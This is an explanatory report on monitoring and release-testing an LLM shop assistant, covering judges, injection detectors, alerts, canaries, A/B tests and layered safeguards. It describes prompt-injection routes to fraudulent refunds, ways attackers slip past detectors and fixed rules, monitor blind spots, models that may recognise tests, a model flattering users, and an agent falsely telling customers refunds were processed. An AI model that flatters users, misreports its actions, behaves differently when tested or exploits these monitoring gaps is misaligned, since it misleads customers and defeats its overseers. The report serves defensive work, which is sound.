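Scoring each request with an LLM judge costs money, so most teams score only some of their traffic. Braintrust suggests 1–10% for high-volume applications and 50–100% for low-volume or critical ones.

A small random sample is usually enough to monitor quality. If 95% of the shop's refund answers are right, a random sample of 1,000 will give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. A sample that size would clearly show the fall from 95% to 88% after the provider's model update. The margin of error is nearly the same whether the sample is drawn from 10,000 answers or ten million.

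Random sampling is much worse at finding individual attacks. Scoring a random 10% of the shop's traffic catches about nine of the 100 attacks each day, and a better detector can't catch the 90 or so that are never scored. A one-off attack has a 9% chance of being caught. An attacker who needs 20 attempts is easier to find, since the chance of catching at least one attempt is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%.

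The shop should therefore score every request that led to a refund and a small random sample of the rest. Whether a tool allows this depends on when it samples. Braintrust's filters can use the finished span's contents, including its output. Pydantic's *online evaluation*, part of a Python library, samples before the function runs, which saves work but means the choice can't depend on what the function did.

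Another approach is to run a check that uses very little compute on all traffic and a better one on whatever looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter of this kind against requests for help with dangerous weapons. Its first stage is a small calculation on the model's own internal activity, which adds almost no compute. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this stage passed about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious vulnerability.

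A flag rate of 0.05% means that the false-positive rate on that traffic was at most 0.05%. At the shop, this would produce at most 500 false alarms a day alongside 90 real ones, so at least 15% of alerts would be real. These figures may not carry over, because weapons questions are easier to distinguish from ordinary shopping than fraudulent refund requests, which can look exactly like honest ones. A shop that rents its model also can't access the model's internal activity, so it would need a small separate classifier as its first stage.

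### How accurate judges and detectors are

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, is one of the few public measurements of LLM judges that use real customer conversations. A model's ratings of customer sentiment matched people's in 87% of 500 randomly drawn chats. The kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82. This is encouraging, but sentiment is fairly easy to judge. A customer's mood is visible in the message, whereas a judge needs the policy and the order record to know whether a refund answer is correct. Even on mood, the model sometimes misread a neutral question as a complaint because it didn't have the earlier history.

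Judges do worse where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On that easiest quarter, a judge scored 0.93 for agreement with the people when it gave yes-or-no verdicts, but only 0.63 when it used a graded scale. The shop would do better to ask its judge whether a reply contradicts the returns policy than to ask for a mark out of five.

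The most worrying result comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which compared automated checks with an exhaustive human reading of conversations from a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The checks caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch, and none of 23 confirmed defects in a batch of 100 conversations. A test program, not real users, played the customers.

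The judge flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the order-confirmation step or the contents of the cart. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of those 114 notes ended up under brand voice. The company's pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing response or a broken fixed rule. Much of the 0% therefore comes from the scoring form and how the judge's output was connected to the check, which the company could fix in an afternoon. Still, Zhang and colleagues also found that the checks were weakest on problems that span several turns, such as an assistant losing track of which order the customer had confirmed. A shop assistant that handles refunds could easily make the same mistake.

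A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. If a judge flags a share q of replies, catches a share d of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the true share of bad replies is approximately

(q − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a statistical method from 1978. Suppose the shop's judge flags 8% of refund answers, and a human check shows that it catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of right ones. The corrected error rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 6.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version that also allows for a judge that is better on some kinds of reply than others. Neither method works for a check that never flags anything, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because it gives no signal to correct.

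Attack detectors vary far more than judges do. Liu ran 15 of them on the text that tools return to an agent, including 1,533 harmless outputs from simulated retail and airline customer service and 584 with a planted instruction. At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 93% of the harmless outputs. Liu then adjusted each detector to a 1% false-positive rate and compared the share of attacks each one caught. PIGuard, for example, caught 95% on a public benchmark that resembles its training data, 53% in the retail simulation and 2% on AgentDojo. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 100% in the retail simulation and 82% on AgentDojo. Its training data included text that looks like tool output, but none of the attacks in the test.

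These detection rates are upper limits, since Liu used only fixed attacks. The false-positive rates should be more reliable, and they were fairly consistent between the two simulations. A team can also measure them on its own traffic without running attacks.

Even so, a test of this size is too small to settle the shop's base-rate problem. Four detectors flagged none of the 1,533 harmless outputs. By the same 3/n rule used for a clean red-team run, this shows only that their false-positive rates are probably below 0.2%. At the shop, a 0.2% rate would mean 2,000 false alarms a day, even with one check per request. To support a claim that its rate is below 0.01%, a detector would need to process about 30,000 harmless outputs without flagging any. The shop could approximate such a test by running the detector silently on a day's traffic and counting the flags. Because almost all of the traffic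 is harmless, the flag rate is a good upper estimate of the false-positive rate.

Customers' wording can raise the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks or discuss security, and their strongest detector flagged 38% of them. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure does not predict the rate on ordinary traffic. But customers can also use wording that such detectors learn to associate with attacks, such as "ignore my last message and cancel the return instead."

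### How long an alert takes

Detection delay is the time between a harmful event and a response from a person or program. It includes the time for the span to end and reach the platform, the evaluator to run, the alert rule to make its next check, and a person to read the message. The first two steps usually take seconds, or minutes if there is a backlog. The alert rule often takes longer. LangChain's LangSmith lets users average a metric over five or 15 minutes. Future AGI's *Alerts and monitors* describes checks that run every 60 minutes by default and can run as often as every five.

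When someone can repeat a harmful action, the total loss depends on how long the alert takes. If an attacker can extract a £38 refund every minute, an alert after five minutes would limit the shop's loss to £190, compared with £2,280 after an hour, but neither alert would prevent the first refund.

An alert on a badly chosen metric may never fire. Suppose the shop sets an alert on the share of requests that its detector flags. The share is 1.000% with no attacks and 1.009% with 100 attacks, so no sensible threshold would separate the two. An alert on a count works better, such as one that fires when the code check finds a single refund to a card that is not on the order. Langfuse's alerts can count filtered scores, and Braintrust's *Set up alerts* distinguishes alerts on individual logs from alerts on a time window.

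Quality alerts rely on averages, which require enough scored answers, so a lower sampling rate saves money but slows detection. With 200 scored refund answers an hour, a fall from 95% to 88% stands out within the hour. Chance alone often produces a dip of that size when only 20 are scored an hour, so the team must either wait most of a day or accept false alarms.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors flag misuse at the right moment. It defines a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal. In one conversation, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would correctly identify the attack but come too late to stop it.

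The typical window was two messages long for prompt injection and ten for attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Pramod and colleagues ran 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 conversations, many partly or wholly written by a language model. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated injected from harmless conversations almost perfectly, while those that judged the content of the conversation did little better than guessing. All the monitors struggled to raise the alarm within the window when the harmful goal was split across requests.

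With a two-message window, any monitor that waits for the request to finish is too late to prevent the first loss. Braintrust scores requests in the background so that customers don't have to wait, so its scores cannot stop a refund. Once the shop's code has sent the money or emailed out a customer list, an alert can help the team stop the next attack and repair some of the damage, but it cannot undo the action. Preventing the first loss requires a permission check, a guardrail or a person's approval before the tool call.

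The shop could also make refunds reversible, which it can't do for leaked data. If it held refunds in a queue for an hour before paying them, a reviewer who saw an alert in time could cancel them. Honest customers would barely notice the wait, since card refunds often take days to arrive.

### The privacy of stored conversations

To score replies, the shop has to store them, along with the customers' messages and the order records that the assistant read. The messages include personal details, such as illnesses, deaths and which neighbour took in a parcel. The monitoring platform then holds a second copy of all this, often on another company's servers. Using an LLM judge from an outside provider sends the same text to one more company.

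In workshops described by Rao and colleagues, participants named privacy and security as a barrier to monitoring, and one asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Deleting names is not enough, because timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

Default settings differ between products, so a team should check them before launch. Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source program that sits between applications and model providers, records prompts and replies unless the team turns on the settings that hide them, unlike OpenTelemetry's conventions. Envoy AI Gateway's *GenAI Distributed Tracing* warns that hiding the text prevents people and LLM judges from evaluating the requests. If the shop hid the text, it would still have latency and cost figures but would learn nothing about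 the 60-day answer.

The usual compromise is redaction, where the collector strips card numbers, email addresses and postal addresses before the trace reaches the platform. But careless redaction can remove evidence the evaluator needs. If every card number becomes "[card]", the evaluator can't tell whether the refund went to the right card. The shop could instead use a secret key to replace each card number with a code that is always the same for that card. The evaluator could then check that the two codes match without seeing the card numbers. Free text is harder to redact, because a pattern that finds 16-digit numbers will miss a sentence about a customer's operation.

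Limiting access reduces the exposure of any sensitive text that redaction misses. Most engineers need only the operational figures, so the shop could restrict conversation text to the few people who review flagged cases and log each time they open a conversation. Those reviewers would read fewer conversations if the detector raised fewer false alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate, they would unnecessarily read messages from about 10,000 honest customers a day.

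Short retention limits how much a single breach can expose. The shop might delete conversation text after 30 days but keep scores, costs and tool names for a year, which would be enough to plot quality over time. However, some problems take longer than 30 days to discover. A customer may dispute a refund after two months, and a fraudster may spread attempts over several months. The shop can keep the traces of confirmed incidents for longer, with personal details removed, but it will have already deleted the early attempts that nobody recognised.

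## Release gates, canary releases and A/B tests

Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a newer model. Before releasing the new version to every customer, the team has to decide whether it is better than the old one. The team can compare the two at several stages between the test copy and full release.

In an offline experiment, the team runs the old and new versions on the same saved cases and compares their scores. A release gate can use these scores to block a change. In a shadow run, the new version answers copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's answers. A canary release briefly exposes a small share of customers to the new version. An A/B test randomly assigns customers to the two versions and compares an outcome, such as how many get their problem solved.

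| Comparison | Who sees the new version's answers | What it can show about quality | What it can show about security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline experiment | The team | Differences on saved questions | Whether known attacks work |
| Release gate | The team | Whether scores have fallen below a set level | Whether a known attack works again |
| Shadow run | The team | The next reply to today's questions | The response to attacks written for the old version |
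| Canary release | A few customers | Large faults | Very little |
| A/B test | Many customers | The effect on customers | Changes in frequent abuse |

### How a gate blocks a release

When a command-line program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero means success. Most software teams use a continuous integration (CI) service, such as GitHub Actions, to run a list of commands whenever an engineer proposes a change. If a command returns anything other than zero, the service normally stops and marks the change as failed.

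According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the tool's test command returns exit code 100 if at least one test fails or the pass rate is below a threshold, which is 100% by default. It returns 1 for any other error. Both codes stop the release, but an engineer can tell from the code whether the assistant gave bad answers or the run itself broke, perhaps because an access key had expired.

With Langfuse, the team writes the rule in code. The sample script in Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD* runs a support agent on a saved dataset, averages the scores and raises a RegressionError if the average accuracy is below 0.95 or missing. The GitHub job then fails and posts the scores as a comment on the proposed change. Engineers can still merge the change unless the team marks the job as required in GitHub's settings, which Langfuse's *LLM regression testing* recommends for a binding gate. Langfuse has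 no red-teaming function and suggests keeping Promptfoo for that, so the shop could run both tools on the same change.

Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* has a sample script for a 95% gate that divides the passes by the passes plus the failures, ignoring tests that ended in an error. A run with 19 passes, one failure and 180 timeouts would therefore score 95%. Another sample stops the build for critical security failures, which it identifies by searching the error message for "security" or "injection". It would miss a refund to a stranger's card if the message were only "wrong destination". The shop should require nearly all tests to finish and should label its severe tests explicitly.

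A security gate should also rerun a saved set of attacks, so that scores stay comparable from one version to the next.

### Unstable tests

A gate that allows no failures works for ordinary code, but LLM outputs and LLM judges both vary between runs. Suppose the shop has 200 valid tests, and a good version of the assistant passes each of them in 98% of runs. If the results are independent, the chance that all 200 pass is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The gate would block nearly every good release, and engineers would soon start rerunning it until it passed.

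Repeating the tests helps only if the team also changes the rule for passing. Promptfoo can run each test several times, but if every run still has to pass, a release has more chances to fail in 600 runs than in 200. Taking the majority result of three runs raises each test's pass rate to 99.9%. The team could instead keep single runs and accept a release that passes at least 95% of the tests, or add a rule that a few severe tests must never fail. The table compares these rules for a good release and for a bad one that always fails five refund-fraud tests.

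| Rule | Runs needed | Good release passes | Bad release passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 tests pass once | 200 | 1.8% | 0% |
| All 200 tests pass by majority of three | 600 | 79% | 0% |
| At least 95% of tests pass | 200 | 99.8% | 80% |
| At least 95% pass, and five severe tests pass ten times each | 245 | 99.8% | 0% |

The third rule is dangerous because it treats all failures alike, so a release that issues refunds to strangers' cards can still score above 95%. It can also miss a general decline. If the average pass rate fell from 98% to 93%, the release would still pass the gate about one time in six.

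The table does not show that majority votes can also miss intermittent faults. An assistant that refunds the wrong card in 30% of runs will pass a majority vote over three runs 78% of the time. Requiring all of ten runs to pass would catch the same fault 97% of the time. Even a 2% chance of paying a stranger is a real defect, unlike the noise from a judge that misreads 2% of good replies.

The last rule therefore needs a reliable grader. If a judge had a 2% chance of wrongly failing each of the 50 severe runs, the gate would block 64% of good releases. A few lines of code that compare the card in the refund request with the card on the order would almost never make that mistake. Langfuse similarly advises blocking releases on fixed code checks and treating judge scores as warnings until they prove stable. It also suggests setting a judge's threshold below the usual score, such as 0.80 for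 a baseline of 0.88. With only 20 test cases, one unstable answer moves the average by 0.05.

*Stop Shipping Vibes*, one developer's account of testing a role-play coaching product, describes a gate that uses both tools. Promptfoo sends about 150 attacks for each proposed change and about 800 overnight, and the gate blocks a change if more than 5% succeed. If the true rate of successful attacks were 7%, a change would still pass the 150-attack test about one time in six. This gate may be acceptable for an agent that typically fails by dropping out of character, but the shop couldn't accept 5% of refund fraud attempts succeeding.

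### Shadow runs

*Shadow tests*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a basic shadow run, in which the service copies live requests to the new version, returns only the old version's responses to the application, and can log the new version's responses for comparison. AWS presents the method mainly as a way to measure speed and error rates. LiteLLM's *Shadow Evaluations* adds a quality comparison, in which an LLM judge compares the two answers without labels showing which version produced each. LiteLLM, which sells software for routing requests between models, reports that its router matched or beat its current model on 88.1% of judged responses. Because that figure combines ties and wins, it doesn't show whether the router was better more often than it was worse.

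The shop's shadow version must not issue real refunds. The team can let it read order records but replace the refund tool with a fake one that only logs the request. Even copied traffic that changes no records can affect the live system. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes two versions that share a cache, where the copied requests make the cache look more effective than it is.

In longer conversations, the customer's next message responds to the old version, even if the new one asked for an order number where the old one answered at once. The team can fairly compare the two versions' next replies at each point, but it can't see how a whole conversation with the new version would have gone.

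Real attacks also reach the shadow version. The fake refund tool shows whether that version would have issued a refund, and reviewers can start with refunds that the new version requested and the old one did not. This is a safe way to find some security failures. But the attackers wrote their messages in response to the old version, so a clean result doesn't show how the new version would respond to an attacker who could read its replies.

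### Canary releases

In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but serves only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. Limiting its traffic protects most customers but makes the fault easy to miss on a dashboard for the whole service. The team needs separate figures for each version.

A canary release should also compare the two versions over the same period. A new assistant launched on Monday will get different questions from those the old one answered over the weekend. Google also warns that an errors-per-hour figure in a 30-minute canary includes errors from before the canary began. Each customer should stay on one version throughout a conversation, because otherwise a promise in the new version's reply may affect the old version's next answer.

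Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* suggests a first stage of a few hours to a day. This gives a sample large enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes or 200 milliseconds of extra delay, but too small to detect subtle changes. Later stages, such as 10% and 50% of traffic, make smaller differences detectable.

A small canary gives less protection against attackers. If the shop assigns 1% of accounts to the new version, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of reaching it. One successful attempt may be enough to copy many customers' records. Google's calculation covers only availability and, according to a footnote, leaves out incidents such as data leaks. If the new version has new powers, the shop should also cap refunds and restrict which records the new version can read during the canary.

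### Two release decisions

Because an A/B test assigns customers at random, any difference in outcome comes from the version or from chance. Fin, which sells a customer-support agent of the same name, has published an unusually detailed account of its testing. It first replays a few thousand past conversations through the old and new versions, and people and LLM judges assess the answers. An A/B test then measures the resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent resolves. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms it or doesn't need a human afterwards. Fin also increases exposure in steps, so a change may run unseen by customers at first, then serve 1% of traffic, then more.

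In 2024, Fin blocked a release that gave its agent each customer's full conversation instead of a summary of the issue. One of Fin's judges, which looks for claims that the sources don't support, had flagged many more answers than before. The agent had started promising things it could not do, such as telling customers that it had already processed their refunds. Fin spent about two months on prompts, replays and reviews, and the version it finally shipped had a higher resolution rate and fewer unsupported claims than the original.

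Fin doesn't publish the error rates, so the size of the problem is unclear, and it doesn't say at which stage the judge detected it. But the example shows why one business metric is not enough. A customer who believes a refund is on its way has no reason to ask for a human, so a false promise can count as a resolved conversation. Fin has also held back changes that clearly improved the resolution rate because judges found other problems, such as worse handoffs to human staff.

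OpenAI made the opposite decision in April 2025, when it released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead, completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

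The choice of metric probably contributed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI also uses those ratings in its A/B tests. The A/B test may therefore have favoured the same flattery that the training rewarded. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

### How many requests a comparison needs

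The size of an A/B test depends on the difference it has to detect. Teams commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of requests needed for each version is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes in the old and new versions. The table applies this to the shop's one million requests a day, assuming that one request in 20 is about a refund.

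| Change to detect | Requests per version | Time with an even split | Time for a 1% canary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct refund answers fall from 95% to 88% | 4,900, including 245 about refunds | 14 minutes | 12 hours |
| Bad answers rise from 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 22 minutes | 18 hours |
| Successful attacks rise from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 requests | 784,000 | 38 hours | 78 days |
| Successful attacks rise from 5 to 7.5 in a million requests | 15.7 million | 31 days | Over 4 years |

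The last row is the most realistic for the shop. Only 100 of its million daily requests are attacks, so five successful attacks in a million requests would mean that 5% of attacks succeed. A canary needs 30–40% fewer requests than the table shows because its comparison group is so large, but the shop would still have to wait more than two years.

Ordinary experiments therefore measure quality well but rare security failures poorly. Waiting for enough data can also let more attacks succeed. In the third row, the new version would allow about 39 more successful attacks than the old one during the 38-hour test.

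A quality test should still run for longer than 22 minutes. Fin recommends running tests for whole weeks, because Monday's traffic differs from Saturday's, and setting the sample size in advance so that nobody stops early on a lucky result. Messages from one customer also tend to resemble each other, so the team should count conversations or customers instead of individual requests. Most teams have far less traffic than this shop, and at 10,000 requests a day even the test in the second row would take a day and a half with an even split.

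The formula also assumes that the team knows which outcomes were bad. Suppose an LLM judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. Detecting the rise from 1% to 1.5% would then take about 40,000 requests per version, which the shop could still collect in two hours. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other requests would raise the third row's requirement from 784,000 to about 79 million requests per version, and collecting them would take more than five months of the shop's entire traffic.

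Offline experiments and shadow runs can be much smaller because both versions answer the same requests. They need the fewest requests when the new version repeats every mistake the old one made and adds some of its own. About 1,600 shared requests would then be enough to detect the rise from 1% to 1.5%. Real comparisons need more, since each version's mistakes vary between runs.

### Attackers are not randomly assigned

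Random assignment works for honest customers because they don't know which version they have and rarely try to change it. An attacker's first account also gets a random version, but if the old version refuses the attacker, they can open new accounts until one reaches the new version, then tell others what worked. The number of attacks on each version then depends on how the versions respond, so attacks are no longer randomly assigned and the comparison is invalid.

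Comparing the number of suspected attacks on two versions can even make the weaker one look safer. Suppose the old version resists an attack, so fraudsters try 50 times before giving up, while the new version pays out on the first attempt. A dashboard that counts suspected attacks would show far fewer on the new version.

A few people may also account for most of the attacks, and 500 attempts by one person are closer to one observation than to 500. If ten attackers each use only one account, there is an 11% chance that at least eight of them will be assigned to the same version.

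A/B tests can still measure abuse that is frequent and mostly automated. *Predictive Response Optimization* describes experiments on Instagram and Facebook against scraping, the automated copying of users' information. In one Instagram experiment in spring 2023, Meta added an on-screen warning to the measures it used against suspected bots. Each group had about 800,000 accounts, and over two weeks scraping was 15% lower in the group where the warning was available. The experiment measured the effect correctly, but a month later some scrapers had learned to get round the warning, and the system that chose between measures was using it for only 4% of accounts, down from 13%.

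The shop would do better to compare the security of two versions by attacking both on purpose. In the last row of the table, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 5% to 7.5%. Detecting that rise takes 15.7 million ordinary requests per version but only about 1,500 deliberate attacks on each, which a red-teaming tool can send to a test copy without risking any money. The attacks must be distinct enough to count as separate trials, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack the team included.

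## What two layers catch that one would miss

Red-teaming an LLM application before release and monitoring it afterwards both cost money. The usual argument for doing both is that each catches failures the other misses. Red-teaming covers only attacks that somebody foresaw, while real use brings unforeseen inputs, data and attackers. Monitoring can detect the problems these cause, but only after they have begun.

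*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates layered defences with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. A second layer is useful only to the extent that it catches failures the first one missed, and few people measure that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

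### Checking the premises

Testing can find some attacks that the team did not foresee, because a tool such as Promptfoo writes new ones on every run and can produce wording that nobody on the team would have thought of. But people still choose the risk categories and build the test copy. If the test copy contains the shop's own help pages but not the questions that customers post under them, no run will find an instruction planted in a customer's question. Rao and colleagues make the same point about pre-release evaluations in general, which mostly take place in controlled environments that "cannot account for real-world dynamics".

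Models can also recognise many tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked a model to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Models that recognise a test could behave better during it than in production, though this result doesn't show that they do.

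There is good evidence that real use brings new inputs. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, with simulated patients based on real conversations. Real conversations were still longer and more varied. The simulations reduced the failures that reached patients but did not eliminate them, and *SIM-UT* concludes that live monitoring remains necessary. A model's behaviour also changes while it is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

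Production monitoring can miss failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Many of the monitors had been adapted from those designed for other services, and it was often users who noticed bad output. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably made the gap larger. Most of the incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments, so the study provides little evidence about attacks.

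### The case for monitoring

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes the fullest case for monitoring. (This is a different team from the one behind *Catching One in Five*.) They argue that companies should expect security failures in LLM applications as part of normal operation and prepare to respond to them. They base their approach on endpoint detection and response, in which security teams continuously watch a company's computers for signs of a break-in. They consider red teaming necessary but "intrinsically episodic and anticipatory", so it lags behind attacks that emerge only in continuous operation.

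They divide an application's work into eight stages, which fit the kettle request well:

1. The customer sends a message.
2. The client, the code that coordinates the application, looks up which tools are available.
3. The client sends the model a combined prompt, and the application may draw on help pages, stored memory or other data.
4. The model returns an intermediate response and a plan for using tools.
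5. The client runs the tools, such as the order lookup or the refund.
6. The client puts the results into a final prompt.
7. The model writes the final response.
8. The client delivers it to the customer.

Stages 3 to 5 can repeat, as they did when the assistant looked up the order and then issued the refund. An attack may enter at one stage and do its damage at another. For example, a hidden instruction on a help page enters at stage 3, leads to a refund request at stage 4 and costs the shop money at stage 5. If the team stored only the first and last stages, it would see a polite question and a polite reply and miss the attack.

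Zhang and colleagues list fourteen categories of threat. Five concern manipulation of the application while it runs: prompt injection, adversarial inputs (text or images disguised to get past filters), gradual manipulation of responses, overload or endless loops, and misuse of the application. Two concern poisoning, either of the data that a live system learns from or of the model itself. Four involve leaks: of sensitive data, of one customer's information to another, of memorised training data, and of the model itself through theft. The other three are watermark removal, model drift and misinformation. The paper leaves out attacks during training and ordinary software vulnerabilities. A company that rents its model can leave several of these threats to the provider, including theft and poisoning of the model.

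For each category, the paper describes the routes an attack could take and the signals a team should log. The table below covers eight categories. Its live signals come from the paper, and the other two columns are inferences about the shop.

| Threat | What a test before release shows | What a live signal shows | What neither shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Whether the assistant obeys the planted instructions that testers tried | A recently edited help page that keeps appearing before suspicious refunds | A planted false statement that reads like ordinary help text |
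| Gradual manipulation | Whether scripted long conversations wear down the refund rules | Safety scores that fall from one turn to the next | Pressure spread over several accounts, each with a harmless-looking conversation |
| Overload and endless loops | Whether a step limit stops a known looping prompt | A jump in tool calls or tokens per request | Expensive requests that resemble a demanding customer's |
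| Live data poisoning | Whether the system accepts ratings or pages from unknown sources | A burst of five-star ratings at regular intervals | False ratings that arrive slowly from ordinary-looking accounts |
| Sensitive data leakage | Whether known tricks extract another customer's record | Personal details in a reply, or a search result the customer had no right to see | A private fact in wording that no scanner recognises |
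| Disclosure between customers | Whether two test customers can see each other's answers | A cached answer that belongs to someone other than the person receiving it | A mix-up in a component that logs no customer identity |
| Model drift | How the current version behaves on the day of the test | A change in the mix of questions, the search index or the provider's model | An error that was already present when the team set its baseline |
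| Misuse of powerful tools | Whether an attacker can talk the model into a forbidden action | A refund far larger than usual | Fraudulent refunds of ordinary size, one per account |

The last column mostly contains harm that looks like ordinary business. Neither attack prompts nor anomaly detectors are good at finding it, and the shop may learn of it only from its accounts or a customer's complaint.

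Zhang and colleagues base their argument on analysis and did not run their scheme on a working application, so they report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. These gaps matter because the scheme is large. The fourteen categories contain 43 routes of attack, most with two or three signals each. If a team ran just one check per route, and each independently flagged 0.1% of honest requests, about 4% of honest requests would raise a flag, which is far too many when real attacks are rare. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate complex instruction can look just like an attack, and they recommend running simple fixed checks first and using a model only on risky or ambiguous cases. The paper is most useful as a checklist of what to log. They make a good case that red teaming alone is insufficient, but they do not establish how much monitoring would add.

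### Independent and shared misses

Suppose a new version of the assistant has 100 flaws, and attackers would exploit each equally often. Testing finds 80, and the engineers fix them. Monitoring can catch exploits of 70% of the original flaws. If the two layers' misses are independent, monitoring also catches exploits of 70% of the remaining 20 flaws, or 14. Six flaws escape both layers, which matches the 6% (0.2 × 0.3) that advocates of layering have in mind.

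But monitoring may catch only 30% of the flaws that testing missed. In that case, it catches six of the 20, and 14 escape. The second layer still helps, but it removes less than half as many flaws as simple multiplication would suggest.

The team could easily overlook this difference, because the same monitor can have both catch rates. A monitor that catches 70 of 100 flaws might catch 64 of the 80 that testing finds and only six of the 20 that testing misses. If the team checked the monitor by replaying the red team's successful attacks, they would measure a catch rate of 80%, but the rate that matters after release is the 30% for flaws that testing missed.

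All the monitors in the next table catch 70% of the original flaws.

| Caught among the 80 flaws testing finds | Caught among the 20 it misses | Flaws that escape both layers | Correlation between the misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 6 | 0 |
| 75% | 50% | 10 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 30% | 14 | 0.44 |
| 87.5% | 0% | 20 | 0.76 |

The last column comes from a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. If the layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

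m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is the product of the two layers' miss rates, and the second is the increase from their tendency to miss the same flaws. In the bottom row, the monitor is useless as a second layer even though the correlation is only 0.76. That is the highest correlation these two layers can have, because they miss different numbers of flaws.

The calculation overstates the value of monitoring because it counts a detected exploit as equal to a fixed flaw. A flaw that engineers fix before release harms nobody, but by the time monitoring catches one, the shop has usually paid at least one refund.

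### How much real layers overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured the misses shared by checks on a running agent, though not those shared by testing and monitoring. It used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a good check should block. One check was 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were LLM judges.

One judge missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%), and the rules missed 13.4%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both. In the test, seven did (1.3%). A second judge also missed 10.5%, so 1.1% would get past both judges if their misses were independent, but 29 actions did (5.2%). The second judge was a much worse addition than the rules, even though it missed fewer actions when tested alone.

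Across all pairs of judges, the median correlation was 0.34 or 0.43, depending on whether a request for human review counted as a catch. The higher value is almost the same as the one in the shop's 14-flaw example. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since they overlapped about as much as judges from the same company in the pairs for which Yang had reliable records of the model version.

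The result for rules is less certain. The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions in areas they did not target, such as cloud accounts. On another research team's collection of risky commands, a rule-and-judge pair was only about midway between complete overlap and independence. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on fooling the judge.

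Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards against adaptive attackers. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, a larger share of attacks got through the whole stack than multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates would predict.

### What makes misses coincide

Some shared misses come from the attacks themselves. If an action is hard to recognise as dangerous, two good judges will tend to miss it even if they have nothing in common. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on the method. A team can't remove these misses by changing suppliers, but it can avoid adding to them.

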